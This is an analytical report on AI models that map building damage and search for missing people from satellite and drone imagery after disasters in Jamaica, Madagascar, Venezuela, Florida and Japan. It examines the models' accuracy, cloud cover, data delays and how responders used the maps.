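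1.96 × *N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)].

The last factor is the finite-population correction, which shrinks the margin as the sample covers more of the town. Here the margin is 393, so the interval runs from about 1,730 to 2,520. HASTE's intervals include this correction.

Using the map can make the estimate more precise. In the sample, 85% of the flagged buildings and 5.3% of the others were damaged. Applying those rates to the 2,000 flagged and 8,000 unflagged buildings gives 1,700 + 425 = 2,125 damaged buildings, the same total as before, but the margin of error falls to about 246. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged buildings, where each damaged building in the sample represents 25 in the town. Checking only the flagged buildings would measure the map's precision but not how many damaged buildings it missed.

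Suppose inspectors then visited the same 400 buildings and found serious damage in 20 that looked intact from above. The estimate would rise to 2,625, outside the original interval. A larger image sample would only narrow the interval around an estimate that was too low.

For Black River, Robinson and colleagues estimated 31,000 damaged buildings larger than 50 square metres, with an interval of 26,000 to 37,000. For Montego Bay they estimated 18,000, or 49% of the larger buildings, with an interval of 15,000 to 20,000.

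### Cloud as missing data

Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in the Black River scenes and 17,000 of the 61,000 in Montego Bay. HASTE marks these buildings as unknown, which is better than letting them appear intact, but anyone totaling the damage still has to decide how to account for them.

The published Black River total apparently includes some buildings hidden by cloud. If 31,000 buildings are 62% of the larger ones, there were about 50,000 larger buildings, yet only 45,000 footprints of any size were free of cloud. Extending the estimate to hidden buildings assumes that they were damaged at the same rate as visible ones. The rates may not match, because cloud often gathers over hills, where wind and building types may also differ.

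If 62% of the 45,000 visible buildings were damaged, that would be 27,900 buildings. The damage rate for the whole area could then be anywhere from 25%, if no buildings under the cloud were damaged, to 84%, if all of them were. A confidence interval from a sample of visible buildings doesn't account for this uncertainty. Only new images that show the hidden buildings could narrow the range, because more labels on the existing images would still cover only the visible ones.

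### Two passes over Toamasina

The lab made maps of Toamasina, Madagascar, in February and March 2026, after Cyclone Gezani. The February map covered 90 square kilometres and led to an estimate of 23,000 damaged buildings, or 55% of those larger than 50 square metres. The March map covered 40 square kilometres and led to an estimate of 13,000, or 43%. The total fell mostly because the March map covered a smaller area. The percentage could have fallen because of repairs, but also because the March map covered only parts of the city.

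Comparing the same buildings on both dates avoids that problem, and many did change from damaged to undamaged on the maps. But the February map had high recall and many false alarms, while the March map flagged buildings less readily, so some labels would have changed even without repairs. If 500 of 1,000 buildings were damaged on both dates, and the two maps made independent errors at the published rates, the February map would flag about 614 buildings and the March map 477. About 195 buildings, nearly a third of those flagged in February, would appear to have been repaired. Estimating the number of repairs would require aligned images and, ideally, a sample of buildings checked on both dates.

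### Venezuela: 855 buildings or 58,870

Published counts of damaged buildings in Venezuela after the earthquakes of 24 June 2026 differed by a factor of almost 70. Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* includes both the lowest and highest counts. The president of the National Assembly reported 855 damaged buildings, including 189 total collapses. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who work with Sentinel-1 radar, estimated that 58,870 buildings were likely damaged or destroyed. They described their figure as preliminary and unverified on the ground.

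Microsoft's optical map flagged 8,400 buildings, a seventh of the radar figure. The two numbers do not necessarily conflict. The optical map covered 210 square kilometres of the La Guaira coast, whereas the radar estimate covered the whole affected region, which included several states. The methods also differ, since the optical model detects visible destruction inside a building's outline and the radar method detects abrupt surface changes consistent with damage.

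In *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS gives the same reasons for the spread and advises treating the satellite figures as a range. All the sources it compared ranked La Guaira as the worst-hit state, but they differed on whether Carabobo or the Capital District came second. ACAPS also has more confidence in estimates where sources agree. That is sensible only if the sources make different mistakes, but sources that use overhead images can all miss the same damage, such as a cracked column.

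*2026 Venezuela earthquake*, a dataset from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which organises volunteer mappers, allows a fairer comparison. The team ran a damage model trained on xBD and compared its results with the Microsoft and radar maps, area by area. In four coastal areas of La Guaira state, the team's model flagged 7,260 of 50,729 buildings, or 14%. Microsoft's model, trained on local labels, flagged 12% along much of the same coast. The two figures are close only because the 14% includes minor damage. The team's model graded only 3% of the buildings as having major damage or worse. The two maps may also have flagged different buildings.

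The sources do conflict in Caracas. For the same part of the city, the team's optical model flagged 13,827 of 157,252 buildings, 87% of them with minor damage, while the radar map detected no damage. Inspections did find damage. According to El Carabobeño's *Más del 70% de las viviendas afectadas por los terremotos en Caracas* (2026), engineers had tagged about a quarter of the buildings yellow (habitable with caution) or red (not habitable). The mapping team explains that damage in Caracas is largely inside buildings or in weak lower storeys, which an image from directly above does not show. It therefore offers its Caracas map only as a screening aid.

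The table compares the main counts. The Copernicus figure comes from ESA's *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes*, and the inspection figures come from Alba Ciudad's *Ingeniero Francisco Garcés* (2026) and NTN24's *7.147 edificaciones evaluadas en Caracas y La Guaira presentan daños estructurales*.

| Evidence | Area | What it counts | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, Microsoft | La Guaira coast | Flagged as damaged | 8,400 of about 69,000 visible |
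| Optical, OpenStreetMap team | Four areas of La Guaira state | Minor damage or worse | 7,260 of 50,729 |
| Optical, OpenStreetMap team | The same four areas | Major damage or destroyed | 1,644 of 50,729 |
| Copernicus emergency mapping | Greater Caracas and La Guaira | Damaged | More than 3,000 |
| Radar | Whole affected region | Surface change consistent with damage | 58,870 |
| Field inspections, during July | La Guaira | Yellow or red tag | 3,670 of 6,907 inspected |
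| Field inspections, after one month | Caracas, La Guaira and Miranda | Yellow or red tag | 14,346 of 32,485 inspected |

The inspections show that the early official count did not measure total damage, since engineers had given red tags to 1,885 buildings in La Guaira alone. They do not show which satellite map was best. A tag describes whether people can safely use a building, and Alba Ciudad quotes the head of the inspections as saying that a red tag does not necessarily mean demolition. As far as the published accounts show, the inspected buildings were not a random sample, so the 53% with yellow or red tags in La Guaira cannot be applied to the whole state.

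Even so, judging by the totals, optical maps appear to have missed a good deal of serious damage. After a month, engineers had red-tagged 7,147 buildings in three states. The OpenStreetMap team's model had graded 3,397 buildings in Caracas and the four coastal areas as having major damage or worse. Some of the difference must come from the different definitions and from Miranda, which the map did not cover as a separate area. Matching each tag to a building footprint, as in Rolling Fork, would show how many unsafe buildings each map had missed.

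Robinson and colleagues give no precision or recall for their Venezuelan map. If its error rates were within the range of their earlier responses, the 8,400 flagged buildings would imply between about 6,800 and 10,900 damaged ones, where "damaged" mostly means that an expert could see the damage from above. The OpenStreetMap team had volunteers check its La Guaira map through MapSwipe, an app for reviewing satellite images. The International Charter, through which space agencies share disaster imagery, lists a Venezuelan product on its page *Earthquake in Venezuela* as "AI generated, Human validated". Responders who see such a label should ask whether the people who validated the product visited the buildings.

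### What responders did with the maps

In Rolling Fork, the Red Cross received the map two days after the tornado to inform the following week's fieldwork. The Red Cross later sent more than 800 workers to the disaster and assessed over 3,500 homes across Mississippi. The published study reports the map's accuracy in detail but gives no example of a decision the map changed.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used AI damage maps to plan rubble removal in Venezuela. Five days after the earthquakes, it combined the maps with building heights and engineering assumptions to estimate that La Guaira had 1.2 million tonnes of debris. It attributed about 915,000 tonnes to damaged buildings and most of the rest to household goods. UNDP's *The Power of Data* reports that field checks and sharper images later raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes, and that every early report included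 a warning that inspectors needed to validate the estimates.

UNDP's *Venezuela earthquakes debris estimate nearly doubles to 2.1 million tonnes* (2026) explains that the new figure also includes the Capital District, which the first one left out. The 75% increase therefore does not measure the first map's error, and without separate figures for the two areas, nobody can tell how much of it came from correcting the estimate for La Guaira. UNDP gave the revised analysis to the Venezuelan authorities, who had already begun clearing debris.

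UNDP also credits its rapid assessments with helping in other emergencies. *Better crisis data, faster recovery*, by Qehaja, who leads UNDP's assessment team, describes how the agency combined maps of Madagascar's 2026 cyclones with data on poverty and services to identify communities that were already struggling. In southern Lebanon, where fighting restricted access, the agency used satellite images to estimate US$1.38 billion in building damage. Qehaja gives no accuracy figures for either case. Both uses depend on totals and district-level results, so they can tolerate many errors on individual buildings as long as false alarms and misses roughly balance.

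The World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026) estimated the direct damage from the Venezuelan earthquakes at US$19.6 billion, a quarter of it in La Guaira. The World Bank calibrated its model using satellite damage assessments, ground surveys and other reports, so agreement between the estimate and the satellite maps would not be independent evidence that the maps were right.

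## Drone imagery and models used in real emergencies

In *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) say they know of only two damage models that have been used alongside drone crews during a disaster. One mapped four images of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. The other is their own, Texas A&M's CLARKE, which Florida used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene the same year.

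Case reports on such deployments describe slow connections, overworked staff and unreadable files, which no benchmark includes. The reports contain much less information about accuracy. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, give the fullest account of the two hurricanes and stress that it does not assess whether the labels were correct.

### Debby and Helene

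Florida State University flew the drones as part of a state task force, and researchers at Texas A&M ran the model remotely. The researchers used the U-Net with attention, which had scored best of their eight drone models on unseen disasters. The agencies in charge chose where to fly for their own purposes, so the researchers could use only the suitable images from those flights. Pennsylvania's emergency management agency also asked them to run the model on photographs taken from a crewed aircraft, which showed flooding from Debby's remnants.

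| Place | Date (2024) | Aircraft | Ground sample distance | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida (Debby) | 6 August | Drone | 4.5 cm | 14.1 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania (Debby) | 16 August | Crewed | 9–11 cm | 456 GB |
| Mayo, Florida (Helene) | 27 September | Drone | 1.65 cm | 7.0 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida (Helene) | 28 September | Drone | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |

The three Florida flights covered 415 buildings. Manzini and colleagues report that the model took about 18 minutes to label them all, or 2.6 seconds per building. The researchers inspected all the output before any went to emergency managers, and withheld the results for Dekle Beach. The 415 buildings apparently include the 46 in Dekle Beach, so emergency managers received labels for at most about 370 buildings during the two responses.

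The model transferred poorly to Pennsylvania. Its developers attribute this to the terrain, since the training images contain no mountains. But the Pennsylvania images also came from a different kind of aircraft, had pixels about twice as wide as those from Branford, and showed river flooding instead of coastal storm damage. Any of these differences could have contributed to the poor transfer, and the published accounts include no scores that would help separate their effects.

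### An image too coarse for the model

At Dekle Beach, the crew had a weak connection, so they shrank the orthomosaic to 15 megabytes before sending it. This was sensible for the emergency managers, who got the image sooner and could still make out a partly collapsed building in it. But it created a severe covariate shift for the model, because a house 10 metres wide spans 200 to 500 pixels in a typical drone image and only 40 in the shrunken one.

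The researchers judged the model's output invalid and did not send it on. They received the full image only after the field crews had gone home. When they ran the model on the full image, it labeled 82.6% of the buildings differently than before.

A developer who planned only for known cameras and flight heights would not have expected an image this coarse, because the connection caused the coarseness. Manzini and colleagues conclude that drone models must handle a much wider range of resolutions. A simpler safeguard would also have helped. An orthomosaic's file normally records the width of its pixels, so software could warn the user when that width is far outside the training range.

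The crew might also have sent the model a crop of each building instead of a shrunken map. A crop 30 metres square, at 3 centimetres per pixel, has a million pixels and takes up roughly 0.3 to 0.5 megabytes as an ordinary compressed photograph. Crops of all 46 buildings would need about 15 to 25 megabytes, not much more than the file the crew sent. Managers would still want the small overview map, and someone in the field would need software to cut out the crops.

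A second problem was that the building outlines, which the researchers took from an existing map, did not line up with the drone image. Correcting the 46 outlines at Dekle Beach by hand took 13 adjustments, with an average shift of about 31 pixels. That is only 0.6 to 1.5 metres if the full image had the 2 to 5 centimetre pixels usual for drones. But 39.1% of the labels changed when the researchers ran the model with the corrected outlines. In one example from Pennsylvania, six of seven labels changed.

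They made these corrections at Dekle Beach after the response. During an emergency, staff either delay the map to correct the alignment or accept the misalignment. Some of the labels that reached managers may therefore be misaligned.

### Disagreement and error

The coarse image changed 82.6% of the model's labels, and the misaligned outlines changed 39.1%. Each percentage comes from comparing two runs of the same model. Neither is an error rate, because nobody checked the runs against the true damage. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of 46 buildings, with 38 labels changed by the coarse image and 18 by the misaligned outlines.

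If the run with corrected outlines was right about all 18 buildings whose labels changed, misalignment lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points. If each run was right about nine of them, misalignment had no net effect on accuracy. Both runs could also be wrong about the same building, since there are several damage levels.

In their later paper, Manzini and colleagues nonetheless describe the 39.1% as a performance loss of "at least" that size, which is also how the figure was described earlier. The original comparison does not support this description. On their benchmark, where they had labels to check against, uncorrected outlines lowered macro F1 by only 0.03. The outlines at Dekle Beach may have been further off than those in the benchmark, but a model can also change many labels without becoming much less accurate.

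When two runs give a building different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The runs on the sharp and coarse images therefore made at least 38 errors between them, so one of them, probably the run on the coarse image, was wrong about at least 19 of the 46 buildings (41%). By the same reasoning, either the run with corrected outlines or the run without them was wrong about at least nine buildings.

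The sample is also small, at 46 buildings. Even if they were a random sample of similar buildings, the 95% interval for the share of labels changed by misalignment would run from about 26% to 54%. They all come from one beach community and one flight, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

### A day's wait for the images

In all the 2024 deployments, the researchers waited about a day between hearing that an aircraft had collected images and being able to run the model. The model then took an average of six minutes per Florida flight, less than 1% as long as the wait, so a faster model would have made almost no difference to the total delay.

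Crews in Florida relied on Starlink satellite links and FirstNet, a mobile network for emergency services, and their other duties took priority over sending images. After Helene, one crew carried an orthomosaic to the emergency managers by hand, so the researchers could not run the model on it until the field teams had left. In Pennsylvania, the connection at the scene was an obstacle, and so was the cloud service the state used to share its 456 gigabytes, because the researchers could download from it only through a web browser.

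The same problem had arisen after Hurricane Ian in 2022, as Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023) describe in *Quantitative Data Analysis*. Crews made 281 flights in a week and collected 636 gigabytes. Data managers loaded the images onto hard drives and drove them to universities and emergency operations centres with fast connections. Manzini and colleagues calculated from the distances and file sizes that a wireless link would need to carry about 8 gigabytes an hour, and ideally 60, to be reliably faster than driving. At 8 gigabytes an hour, the Branford images would take under two hours to send and the Pennsylvania images more than two days.

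During the Hurricane Ian response, a software fault also spoiled the data from two mapping missions. It tilted one drone's camera by about 45 degrees when the camera should have pointed straight down, and the crew took the drone out of service.

Running the model where the drone lands would avoid most of the wait, because a damage map is a much smaller file to send than the images behind it. In *Drones4Good* (2023), Merkle, Bahmanyar and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center showed that a gaming laptop is fast enough, taking 9.5 seconds per square kilometre to outline buildings and 3.3 seconds to outline roads. Distribution shift still affected the models. The building model did much worse in Beira, Mozambique, where many houses were smaller than those in its training data, and at a Swiss disaster training ground, where it mistook large tents for buildings. The drone images were also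 much sharper than the training images.

Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE's models now also run on a standard laptop without a connection. David Merrick, who leads Florida State's emergency management programme, told DroneXL (2025) that the system is a "game changer" for rural counties, which could assess damage themselves instead of waiting days for outside information. That benefit depends on local processing, which the 2024 deployments did not have.

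Local processing also makes the human check harder to keep, because a rural county with a laptop and a drone may have no one with the skills to do it. In 2024, the model's own developers stopped the Dekle Beach output. Manzini and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that the check needs someone skilled in machine learning, and that handing out results without one could amount to negligent misrepresentation.

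### From map files to spreadsheets

The researchers had assumed that emergency managers would want map files they could open in geographic software. During Debby, only one specialist at the operations centre could work with these files, and requests soon overwhelmed that person. The model produced labels within minutes, but they were of little use to people who could not open the files.

On the managers' advice, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which any office computer can display. Robin Murphy, who leads the Texas A&M group, told DRONELIFE (2025) that some agencies ask only for the spreadsheet and others only for the coloured overlay.

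Showing damage assessments as an overlay on the imagery, instead of in a spreadsheet, lets readers see when a building's outline lies across a garden instead of a roof. They can't detect that mistake from a spreadsheet row with only an address and the word "destroyed". Adding a small picture of each building with its outline would keep the spreadsheet simple and still let a manager spot the worst errors.

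### What practitioners asked about

After the 2024 season, the Texas A&M team formally trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies. The course covered the system's limitations, the direction its errors tend to take and how to plan flights for it. The trainees surprised the researchers by showing little interest in accuracy, and only one of their questions was about how the team had evaluated the model. They mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit their existing procedures.

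Only 21 of the 91 people trained completed a survey afterwards. Nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 answered "maybe" and one said no. Those nine are 43% of respondents but only 10% of those trained, and the respondents may have been the most interested. They had little chance to use the system in 2025 because no hurricane hit the mainland United States between Milton in October 2024 and Isaias in October 2026, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026).

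Harvard Kennedy School's *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports a similar attitude from tabletop exercises in Florida, where practitioners were open to accepting 50% accuracy if the information arrived within a day. Thomas Manzini, one of CLARKE's developers, concludes that today's models are good enough to use.

A rough map can be worth using if it arrives early. Suppose a storm destroyed 50 of a county's 1,000 houses, and a crew can visit 50 houses today. If the crew chose houses at random, it would reach two or three destroyed ones. A model with a recall of 60% and a precision of 50% would flag 60 houses, 30 of them destroyed, so a crew visiting 50 of the flagged houses would reach about 25 destroyed ones. With a perfect map the crew could reach all 50, but only if the map arrived in time for today's visits.

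The same map would be dangerous for deciding which streets need no visit, because it misses 20 of the 50 destroyed houses. Practitioners' tolerance of errors therefore applies to the use they had in mind, and probably not to every later use. Once a spreadsheet is in a shared folder, its makers no longer control who reads it. In Lake Charles, mistaken damage assessments put repairable houses at risk of demolition.

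A standard of "50% accuracy" is also too vague, because the model could be off by one damage level on the other half, or could be labelling destroyed houses intact. On xBD, a model that labelled every building intact would easily exceed 50% accuracy.

The lack of questions has other possible explanations. The trainer had already covered the system's errors, and some trainees may have assumed that a university would not offer a tool that didn't work. A fire chief can also learn very little from a macro F1 of 0.55. Manzini and colleagues take this last point seriously and call for measures closer to what practitioners care about, which is making faster and better decisions. Accuracy still matters for making better decisions, even if practitioners don't ask about it.

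### CLARKE in 2026

By November 2026, Texas A&M had trained 125 responders from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico. The largest recent trial of the system was an exercise on 19 May 2026, in which 23 drone teams from Florida and Missouri practised sending images to a control room in Tallahassee. Seven of the teams produced the nine orthomosaics that the researchers used to test CLARKE.

The team had replaced the 2024 building model, a U-Net, with a transformer pretrained on satellite images at many scales, so results from one do not carry over to the other. One of the Missouri images had a ground sample distance of 12.7 centimetres, well outside the usual range for drones, but the researchers saw no obvious or persistent failure in any of the images.

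The new model's micro F1 was 0.834. When every building gets exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, so the model labelled roughly 267 of the 320 buildings correctly. But only 31 of the buildings showed any damage, so labelling every building "no damage" would have been correct about 90% of the time.

Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was a weak test of the model, since the images contained no disaster damage. They still call the building component mature and expect it to perform well in new places. The evidence for that is thin, because it comes from two flights in Missouri covering 117 buildings and gives almost no indication of whether the model can recognise a destroyed house there.

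The exercise is more informative about undamaged areas. Crews usually fly where they expect damage, so the training dataset has no orthomosaic entirely free of damage. Even if the model mislabelled all 31 damaged buildings, it made enough errors that it must also have mislabelled about 22 of the 289 intact ones, or 8%. It left some of these unclassified, including a long factory with no visible damage. Shadows in images taken early or late in the day caused other errors, so the researchers advise crews to fly around midday or under cloud when they can.

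The road model greatly overestimated damage, labelling 35% of the road length as damaged when the researchers' own inspection suggested about 5%. Even if it caught every damaged stretch, only about one flagged kilometre in seven would have been damaged. Some road lines did not match the image, so the model assessed verges and planted medians instead of road. It also mistook shadows and dark tar for damage. The developers conclude that the road model is not ready for operational use.

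Manzini and Gottron report that emergency managers in the Florida tabletop exercises strongly favoured maps that showed a route around damaged roads. If a model wrongly marks a road as closed, it can send an ambulance on a long detour or make a neighbourhood look cut off when it is not. Texas A&M still presented road analysis as a way to find safer routes in a November 2026 announcement, a month after the developers reported that it was not ready.

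Uploading images remained the slowest step after the flight. It took about an hour, though nobody timed it exactly, while CLARKE assessed both buildings and roads in an average of 3.5 minutes. All networks were intact during the exercise, so the gap would probably be wider in a real disaster.

Florida planned to use the building model in the 2026 hurricane season. The paper on the exercise, published in October, lists only Debby and Helene as operational deployments, so it has no results from Isaias.

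### Did the maps improve the response?

Texas A&M says CLARKE takes minutes to do an assessment that used to take 18 to 24 hours manually. This comparison leaves out the day it took for the 2024 images to arrive, a delay that a faster model cannot shorten. Manzini and colleagues say they have not yet meaningfully measured the system's effect. They report what they delivered to emergency managers, but do not identify any decision that would have been different without it.

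Researchers would need a comparison group to measure a model's effect on response times. If a storm produces more flights than staff can process at once, researchers could choose at random which flights the model assesses first, then compare how long it took crews to reach the first destroyed house in each area. Without a comparison like this, they couldn't tell whether a quick response after a CLARKE map was due to the map, an experienced county team or a storm that did little damage.

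The 2024 sample also includes only three drone flights, all in one state. However many buildings they covered, that is very few events for judging how the system copes with new conditions. The developers wrote the reports themselves and have an interest in a favourable account. To their credit, they disclosed that output was withheld, that the specialist was overwhelmed and that the road model failed.

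After Typhoon Sinlaku hit Saipan and Tinian in the Northern Mariana Islands in 2026, the drone company FlyGuys (2026) photographed the islands, and its partner TerraFort analysed the images with AI. Ten days after landfall, they had assessed 4,135 homes: 991 destroyed, 2,267 with major damage, 739 with minor damage and 138 "affected". Nobody has publicly checked these labels, but according to FlyGuys, the American Red Cross used the data to issue grants to households whose homes were destroyed or had major damage.

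That makes the boundary between minor and major damage a financial one, with 3,258 homes above it and 877 below. Labels from images also tend to be least reliable at this boundary. The four categories add up to the full 4,135, so the figures include no intact homes and don't show how well the system tells damaged homes from undamaged ones. The companies say a comparable assessment would usually take one to two months, so theirs would save a lot of time for families waiting for money. Their announcement reports no comparison with inspections. Visits to a sample of a few hundred homes would show how many households were placed on the wrong side of the boundary.

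### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Searches for missing people pose a different problem for detectors, because almost every image contains nothing relevant to the search. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker who disappeared on a trail in southern Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. Over about three weeks, drone teams collected 128 photographs and 243 videos. The researchers took two frames from each second of video, which gave them 18,759 images, too many for people to inspect by hand.

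They tried two kinds of detector. The first needs no training and looks for pixels whose colour is unusual for the image. It measures how unusual with the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* is the pixel's colour, *μ* is the average colour of the image and *C* is the covariance matrix of its colours. Dividing by the covariance means that a shade of green counts for little in a forest full of greens, while a red jacket stands out. So does a red leaf, and nearly every image contained some unusual pixels. The researchers therefore grouped these pixels into clusters, ignored clusters of fewer than 209 pixels and discarded images with no clusters left or more than four.

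These rules made the workload manageable, but they could also discard a detection of the missing person. The software first shrank each image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a cluster of 209 pixels in the shrunken image corresponds to a patch about 49 pixels square in a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Someone covered by leaves except for a sleeve might not fill that patch.

The second detector was EfficientDet, a neural network trained on HERIDAL, the collection of wilderness photographs used in the simulations of smoke and darkness. The researchers ran an early version in a hurry and a better-trained one later.

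| Detector | Images flagged | Share of all images | Passed to searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual colours | 5,234 | 28% | 0 |
| EfficientDet, early version | 1,522 | 8% | 4 from the two versions together |
| EfficientDet, later version | 1,377 | 7% | |

People reviewed every flagged image and forwarded four. These show something odd that nobody could immediately explain, but none appears to show a person. Wu-Murad was still missing when the paper came out.

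The later network matched the best published detectors on HERIDAL's test images, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 84% by the standard scoring. In Japan, it repeatedly mistook rocks, bushes and branches for people. Label shift explains part of this difference. HERIDAL's test images contain more than three people each on average, so most of the network's boxes had someone in them, though its scores still imply about three false boxes for every four images. In Japan, with a stricter threshold, it flagged only one image in 14. Nearly all of those flags were bound to be false because hardly any of the images had a person in them. Even if Wu-Murad had appeared in ten of the images and the network had flagged all ten, fewer than 1% of its flags would have been correct.

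The network also routinely missed members of the search team who had walked into the picture, which rarity cannot explain. Nobody knows whether Wu-Murad was in any of the images, so her case can't be used to measure recall, but the searchers accidentally provided a useful test. Searchers are usually upright and easy to see, so a network that misses them is unlikely to find someone lying still under a bush. Other teams could run this test deliberately by placing a few people or dummies in the search area and counting how many the detector finds.

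Manzini and Murphy trace much of the problem to the training images. People in the public datasets often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open and sometimes hold a drone controller. Missing people are often muddy and tend to seek shelter. Some datasets also leave out backpacks and dropped clothing, or count them as false alarms, although searchers would want to see them.

At ten seconds an image, one person would need 52 hours to look through all 18,759 images and under four hours for the 1,377 that the later network flagged. But this saving is useful only if the unflagged images are empty. A team with such a poor detector would do better to use it to decide which images to look at first, then keep going through the rest for as long as the search lasts.

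Missing a person can also be dangerous when drones drop relief supplies. Merkle and colleagues developed a person detector so that a pilot or the drone itself can check that nobody is standing below. On 27 test images containing 410 people, its recall was 66%. If the detector misses a lone person in a third of single images, one image with no detections is not enough evidence that it is safe to release a heavy box. Checking several images from different angles would help, unless the same tree hides the person in all of them.

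Automated searches have also succeeded. Manzini and Murphy cite a 2021 case study of a rescue in the Beskid Niski mountains of south-eastern Poland that used SARUAV, a commercial detection system. Its developers describe the rescue as the first successful one of a lost person with such a tool. One rescue shows that the system can work, but to estimate how often it does, a rescue service would have to log every search that used it. The most useful entries would be those where searchers later found the person inside the area the drone had photographed, because someone could then check the images to see whether the detector had missed the person.
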